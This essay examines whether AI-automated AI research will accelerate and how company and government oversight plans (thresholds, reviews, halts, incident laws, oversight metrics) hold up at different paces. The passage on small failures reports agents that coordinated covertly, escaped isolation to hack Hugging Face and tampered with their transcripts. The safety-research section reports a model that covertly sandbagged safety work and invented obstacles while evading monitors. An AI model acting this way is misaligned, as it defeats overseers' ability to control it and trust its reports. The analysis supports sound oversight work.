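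Agreement between the methods is weaker support than it seems, because most of them rely on recent Anthropic data. Davidson, who read the same METR report, is less confident than the AI Futures Project that an explosion will follow. Chan and colleagues are also more cautious about dates. They extend the trend in time horizons and tentatively expect that by mid-2028 AI will complete months-long research projects.

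### Sudden or gradual

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano argued about the loop long before anyone could measure it. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines an intelligence explosion as a process in which each investment of thought in better thinking increases the return on the next. He compared it to a nuclear chain reaction. On this view, an AI system could pass its critical point before AI had changed the world economy much.

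Christiano, an AI researcher, answered in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that AI systems that are mediocre at improving AI will come before systems that are great at it. He argued that developers will use the mediocre ones as soon as they are worth using, which means much of the acceleration will come early and visibly. He still expected the change to be very fast by ordinary standards. As a test, he predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

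AI's entry into AI research since then looks more like Christiano's account. OpenAI's agents are mediocre researchers that are getting better, and they now finish nearly half of their two-to-four-hour tasks without help. Companies used them long before they could replace anyone. This doesn't rule out a critical point further on, because a chain reaction also builds up smoothly until k passes 1.

Yudkowsky's forecast of the speed of AI progress in mathematics was closer than Christiano's. In an exchange they recorded in early 2022, Yudkowsky gave at least a 16 per cent chance that an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Christiano gave 8 per cent. Two companies' models reached it in 2025. That result favours Yudkowsky's forecast by two to one, which is modest evidence, and it concerns how fast AI improves rather than whether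 it improves itself.

Christiano's own test is still undecided. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, and the world economy has been growing at around 3 per cent. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027 and output doubles in a single year soon afterwards, there will be no time for a four-year doubling first. Companies would then have automated AI research as Christiano expected, but the rest of the economy would have had less warning than he predicted.

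## How oversight plans depend on the answer

AI companies and governments have had to plan how to oversee AI development before forecasters agree on whether AI progress will keep accelerating. Every plan assumes something about how that progress will unfold. The most common plan is to measure what each new model can do and add safeguards when a model becomes dangerous. Developers also expect to learn from small failures before large ones happen, and many hope that AI will do much of the safety research.

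| Plan | Slow rise | Smooth but fast rise | Level jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure, then add safeguards | Works if the tests are good | Works if the warning comes early enough to build the safeguards | A model can pass the threshold between two tests |
| Learn from small failures | People have time to study each failure | New failures arrive before people have fixed the old ones | The first failure of a new kind may be a large one |
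| Use AI for safety research | People can check most of the work | Checking falls behind | Nobody knows yet whether the new model deserves trust |

### How early a warning has to come

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability or research acceleration at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. Safeguards take time to build, so the developer needs a warning line some way below the threshold. In the worst case, a model crosses the warning line the day after a test. Nobody notices until the next test, and only then does work on the safeguards begin. In months of progress at the old pace, the line therefore has to be at least this far below the threshold:

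warning margin = pace × (months between tests + months to build safeguards) + largest likely jump

Suppose a developer tests every three months and needs six months to build the safeguards. If progress continues at the old pace, a margin of nine months is enough. At twice that pace, the margin has to equal 18 months of progress at the old pace, and at ten times, seven and a half years. Allowing for a possible level jump of two years adds 24 months to any of these figures. However, a line set years below the threshold will flag many harmless models.

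Some safeguards take much longer than six months to put in place. Anthropic looked into running its work on isolated networks, and after its first discussions it was sceptical that they are feasible within one to two years, when it thinks powerful AI may arrive. If a safeguard takes two years and progress runs at twice the old pace, the warning has to come two years ahead, which is equivalent to four years of progress at the old pace.

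Other safety work has gone faster than planned. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an in-house method for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters. The method had to be at least as good as all the outsiders the company pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished on 6 October, after seven and a half months instead of ten and a half. But at 1.9 times the old pace, METR's main estimate for Anthropic, the models that the method has to protect made about 14 months' worth of ordinary progress in that time.

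The plan also needs tests hard enough to measure the limits of new models. In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit to the model's abilities (METR, 2026). It couldn't establish one and said it would need to develop more hard tasks. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results were consistent with an advance roughly in line with the trend. A little extra evidence from Anthropic also suggested such an advance. This reasoning is sound if progress is smooth, but without an upper limit, the test results alone could not rule out a larger jump.

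### What happens during a three-month review

If research doubles its pace, a three-month safety review spans what used to be six months of progress, and at ten times the pace it spans thirty. The same applies to the deadlines in recent American laws. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that from January 2027, large AI developers in New York will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. California's law, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic publishes its own risk reports every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

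| Interval | At the old pace | At twice the pace | At ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report in New York | 3 days | 6 days | 1 month |
| Incident report in California | 15 days | 1 month | 5 months |
| Three-month safety review | 3 months | 6 months | 2.5 years |
| Longest usual gap between Anthropic's risk reports | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
| Yearly audit in Illinois | 1 year | 2 years | 10 years |

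These figures assume a constant pace. If progress starts at twice the old pace and smoothly doubles again during the three months, the review spans about 8.7 months' worth of progress at the old pace instead of six.

METR's assessment of Anthropic took 85 days from the start of the work to publication. At 1.9 times the old pace, more than five months' worth of progress would happen in that time, so an outside group could still finish a detailed study while it was useful. At ten times the old pace, the study would describe models more than two years out of date by the old standard.

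Faster progress weakens incident reports much less, since even at ten times the pace, New York's 72-hour deadline covers only a month's worth of progress. But a developer can report only what it has noticed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters were off for eleven months. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's report, adds that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. For a fault like this one, cutting the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours would shorten a delay of almost a year by 12 days.

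The laws may also miss a jump where it would show first, in developers' own research, because developers use new models there before releasing them. On 14 August, for example, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased system, Model 2, that was more capable than Mythos 5. In their paper on a possible intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues write that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover such internal use or don't specify which measurements developers must report. A yearly audit that looked only at released models could miss a whole generation of models.

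### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic has had trouble deciding whether it has crossed a threshold. In its February 2026 risk report, it argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR agreed, but only because of other evidence about the model. It found the report's own evidence inadequate, including a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how far AI could speed up AI research before automating all of it, and recommended measurements that would give earlier warning.

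Anthropic's current policy took effect in July 2026 and includes a threshold for acceleration. As Cotra summarises it, the company meets the threshold when two conditions hold:

1. It observes or expects its models' capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The speed-up is plausibly due to AI automating the research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

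Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, was the first to use the revised threshold. It covers events only up to 15 July, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. Brinsa reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

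In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then. METR published a separate assessment of Anthropic's progress the same day, which Cotra read as showing that the company had now crossed the threshold.

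*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares Anthropic documents whose statements about the threshold changed within days. In an early version of its stock-market filing, the company warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, in the document released with Claude Mythos 5.2, it put that model below the threshold but called the judgement uncertain. On 10 November, it announced in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. Zinner points out that the last two statements can both be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

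That was 118 days after the date the August report covers. At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic's models made more than seven months of ordinary progress between the earliest date METR thinks they may have crossed the line and the day the company announced it.

Part of the delay comes from putting a threshold on a smooth curve. Nothing changes inside a company when its speed-up goes from 1.97 to 2.03, and nobody can measure the difference. METR's interval for Anthropic runs from 1.5 to 2.8, with a main estimate of 1.9. Suppose the speed-up doubles smoothly over a year, rising about 6 per cent a month. The crossing could then come anywhere from nearly seven months before the best guess, if the true figure is 2.8, to about four months after it, if the true figure is 1.5. Mowshowitz notes that successive estimates went from at least 1.5 to about 1.7 and then 1.9 within roughly six weeks in the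 autumn. Some of that rise came from adding more models to the calculation, so it isn't all evidence of a rapid approach to the threshold.

If a level jump had made Anthropic's research five times as fast between two models, everyone would have agreed on when it crossed the threshold, but they would have had no time to prepare. Gradual progress leaves time to prepare, but companies can use that time to argue about whether they have crossed the threshold.

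The words "or expect" in the policy help with this because they let the company act on a forecast. Without them, Anthropic could have kept saying in November that no current model had met the threshold. But outsiders can't easily check an expectation, especially when the company has redacted most of the evidence. A scale with several steps would make the exact crossing matter less. If a company added some safeguards at 1.5, more at 2 and the rest at 3, an error of a few per cent would affect only one step, and the company would have begun work well before anyone calculated 1.97.

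### Halting at OpenAI, alerts at Google DeepMind

In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026). It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains its leading models without live internet access, uses its strongest models to continually test the barriers, and has a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

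The pace of progress makes little difference when a system can be halted in 35 seconds. At ten times the old pace, 35 seconds brings about as much progress as six minutes did before. But someone or something has to notice the problem and give the order first, and this can take much longer than the halt itself.

Pauses also lose more progress as research speeds up. An 11-day pause loses 11 days' worth of progress at the old pace, 22 days' worth at twice that pace and nearly four months' worth at ten times that pace. The safety team still gets only 11 days, unless AI has sped up its work too. So a company in an intelligence explosion would have the strongest commercial reason to keep its pauses short when its safety staff had the most to do.

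OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for its next use. It now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. Writing a safety case requires predicting how a model will behave in new conditions. This is easier when the model differs only slightly from one that staff have used for months. After a level jump, most of the old evidence would concern a much weaker system.

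Google DeepMind uses critical capability levels, with alert thresholds meant to give warning before a model reaches them. Two levels in the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* concern AI research. The acceleration level is AI progress substantially faster than historical rates, though the framework gives no figure. The automation level is a model that can do all the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a comparable cost. FutureSearch, a forecasting service, reports that Google DeepMind's document on Gemini 4 Argon lists both levels as not reached. As of October 2026, FutureSearch put the chance that Google DeepMind will report crossing at least one of them by the end of 2027 at about 31 per cent.

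This doesn't show that Google's research has sped up less than Anthropic's. "Substantially" leaves more room for judgement than "twice", and no outside group has published a study of Google DeepMind like METR's study of Anthropic. Without a common measure, two companies in the same position can report different answers about whether they have met their thresholds.

### Do small failures resemble large ones?

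In the best-known incident of 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents a set of hacking tests to complete in isolation from one another. Chan and colleagues describe how the agents instead coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get private information. The agents also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their actions.

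OpenAI disclosed the incident in July. It caused nothing close to a catastrophe and taught developers a good deal about how groups of agents behave. But by late September another OpenAI model had gained internet access, and the company paused training. If the pace of progress had doubled, the two months between the incidents held four months' worth of progress at the earlier pace. When failures come this quickly, developers may not have applied the lesson from one to every system before the next occurs.

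Learning from small failures also assumes that the next model will fail in roughly the same way as the last. Anthropic's *Risk Report* relies on this assumption when it cites experience with earlier Anthropic models as one reason its current models are unlikely to have severe hidden flaws in their goals. The report also lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". If they do, experience with earlier models is much weaker evidence about current ones.

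Even if progress is smooth, the failures people get to study are a biased sample. Staff catch a weak agent that tampers with its transcript because it leaves traces, but a stronger agent may do it well enough that nobody notices. A fall in known incidents could therefore mean that models have become safer or that they have become better at hiding what they do. Developers can partly tell the two apart by planting known faults and counting how many their monitors catch, but this test is limited by the skill of the people or models who design the faults.

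### Safety research by AI

The oversight plan that depends most on AI also could gain the most from faster progress. If AI makes research ten times as fast, safety research could speed up tenfold. This requires AI systems to do safety work as well as they do other work, or at least to make it obvious when they don't.

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did worse work on safety research without telling staff. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16 per cent when it was presented as research on making models more capable. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance.

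The drop was associated with ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitors, so the finding does not show that the model wanted to escape control. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right in many such cases. It would also have been much less dangerous for this plan, because researchers who know the work isn't getting done can assign it to someone else.

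The change from one model to the next is at least as worrying. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap, so a team that had tested it carefully would have had good reason to trust its successor with the same work. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause. Repeated tests throughout training might catch this kind of gradual change, which looks like a jump when only finished models are compared.

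Safety research could fall behind even if AI is trustworthy. Suppose each year of progress at the old pace creates a year's worth of safety work. If models improve at twice the old pace and safety research runs at 1.25 times its old pace, the backlog grows by nine months of work every year. If both then speed up fivefold, the backlog grows by almost four years of work every year, even though the ratio between their speeds hasn't changed.

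*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect such a lag: safety is harder to measure than capability. A model that hides its misbehaviour can make a failed safety method look successful. A proof assistant's kernel will reject a bad proof however persuasive it is, but safety researchers have no such check for most of their questions. Some defences also require physical work. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one patient at a time.

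A sudden jump in one ability could also help safety, depending on the order in which abilities arrive. If AI becomes good at forecasting how attackers might act before it becomes good at helping them build weapons, governments will have better defences by the time they need them.

### The oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* defines oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, for example by reviewing AI-written code for errors. The oversight gap is the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. Checking takes time and money, so a company may do less of it than it could. Hiring enough reviewers therefore doesn't by itself close the gap.

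Automation can narrow or widen the gap. Agents leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which people would not accept for themselves. If agents take over routine programming, researchers have more time for checking. Better models may also make fewer mistakes. But agents produce more work to check, some of it hard to follow, and researchers who no longer write code may lose the knowledge they need to find errors in it. Each decision also matters more when the next model could be a much larger advance.

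In an invented example, a company makes 100 code changes a day, and people carefully review 80 of them. If 5 per cent of changes contain a serious fault and reviewers catch every fault in what they read, one serious fault a day gets through. Agents then raise the number of changes to 800, an eightfold increase that is about what Anthropic reported for code per person. They also halve the fault rate and make each reviewer three times as fast. Reviewers now read 240 changes a day, and the other 560 contain 14 serious faults, so 14 times as many get through despite the lower fault rate and faster review.

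If the rise is slow, this company could hire and train more reviewers, or use AI reviewers after testing them. If it is fast, the company would have to either slow the agents down or let most changes through unread.

The paper proposes 14 metrics that could show which way the gap is moving. For oversight, it ranks several by how much effort a company would need to start:

| Metric | What it could reveal | Effort |
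|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | How much people leave to AI | Low |
| How researchers spend their time | Whether time saved goes into checking | Low |
| Lists of what AI systems may do | How freely agents can act | Low |
| Incidents in which AI subverts control | Whether agents work against their overseers | Medium |
| Later reviews of how well oversight worked | How many faults got past people | High |

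Other metrics track the extent of automation, such as the number of human researchers, the share of spending that goes to machines rather than people, and how a company divides its compute. None is reliable alone. Greater use of AI in important decisions could be harmless if the AI decides well, but it would be a serious warning if the number of faults were also rising. Some of the numbers are commercially sensitive, so Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments collect them in confidence and perhaps publish industry totals.

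The most informative metric, the later review, is also the slowest. If a team takes three months to find out which faults its reviewers missed, and progress is ten times faster than before, agents will meanwhile have advanced by what used to take two and a half years. Companies would need to use the quick metrics to decide when to stop and wait for the slow one.

### Adjust later or commit now

People who accept all of this can still disagree about policy. Some want governments to watch the evidence and tighten the rules as it comes in. Others want them to commit to limits now, before anyone knows how fast progress will be.

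The first argument for adjusting is that forecasts have often been wrong. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who knows the subject very well, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Estimates still differ on whether the loop accelerates. If lawmakers set a strict limit now and progress then slows by itself, they will have delayed new medicines and other benefits for nothing. The limit may also be based on a test that models have outgrown. Chan and colleagues add that a government could abuse a badly designed limit, for example by slowing every company but its favourite.

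If adjusting turns out to be the wrong choice, it will be because the adjustments come too late. Illinois signed its audit law in July 2026, and the audits start about a year and a half later. In that time, research would make three years' worth of progress at twice the old pace and 15 years' worth at ten times the pace. If the loop accelerates as Chan and colleagues think it could, then about a year and a half after full automation, a year's worth of today's progress would take only five weeks. A legislature that began drafting a law at the first clear sign of acceleration would probably finish after the period the law was meant to govern.

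Limits set in advance don't have this problem. One option Chan and colleagues list is for a government to cap how much a developer's models may improve within a given time. The cap works against both a level jump and a fast smooth rise, and nobody has to settle whether AI caused the speed-up. But someone has to measure the improvement, and METR's estimates for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, so a company near the cap would argue for whichever method gave the lowest figure.

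A limit on one company or country may simply let another take the lead. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic urged an industry-wide pause in June 2026, and the Council on Foreign Relations quotes the company as saying that slowing down "would likely be a good thing" if it were possible. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own while leaving most other restraint to the industry as a whole. As he reads it, Anthropic also warned that it would lose to its rivals unless AI came to improve AI. A binding limit on every developer would remove that excuse, but other countries would have to agree to it and be able to verify compliance.

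Whether to impose limits depends on how likely an intelligence explosion is, how much harm each possible mistake would do, and how well the limits would work. If acting too late would do nine times as much harm as imposing an unneeded limit, and limits always worked, they would be worth having whenever the chance of an intelligence explosion was above 10 per cent. If they worked only half the time, the chance would have to be above about 18 per cent. If the two mistakes were equally harmful and limits always worked, it would have to be above 50 per cent. Two people with the same forecast can therefore reasonably disagree about limits, because they weigh the harms differently or have different expectations of how well governments enforce rules.

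Chan and colleagues recommend that governments prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges. Preparing early leaves a larger warning margin, because preparation takes up most of the time needed to respond. Governments could develop ways to verify an agreement, work out with data centres how to pause particular jobs, and place independent inspectors inside AI companies, as the American nuclear regulator does at power plants. If the explosion never came, these steps would have cost much less than a halt to research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also moved towards rules that bind everyone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes principles for legislation and writes that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

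The mixture's weak point is its trigger, the level of research acceleration at which a rule takes effect. The developer being measured has a strong incentive to dispute the number, and in 2026 it also controlled most of the evidence. Lawmakers could shift the burden of proof to developers by applying the limit by default above a fairly low speed-up, and lifting it for those that show an independent auditor enough data to justify going faster. Withholding evidence would then keep a developer under the limit instead of delaying the limit.
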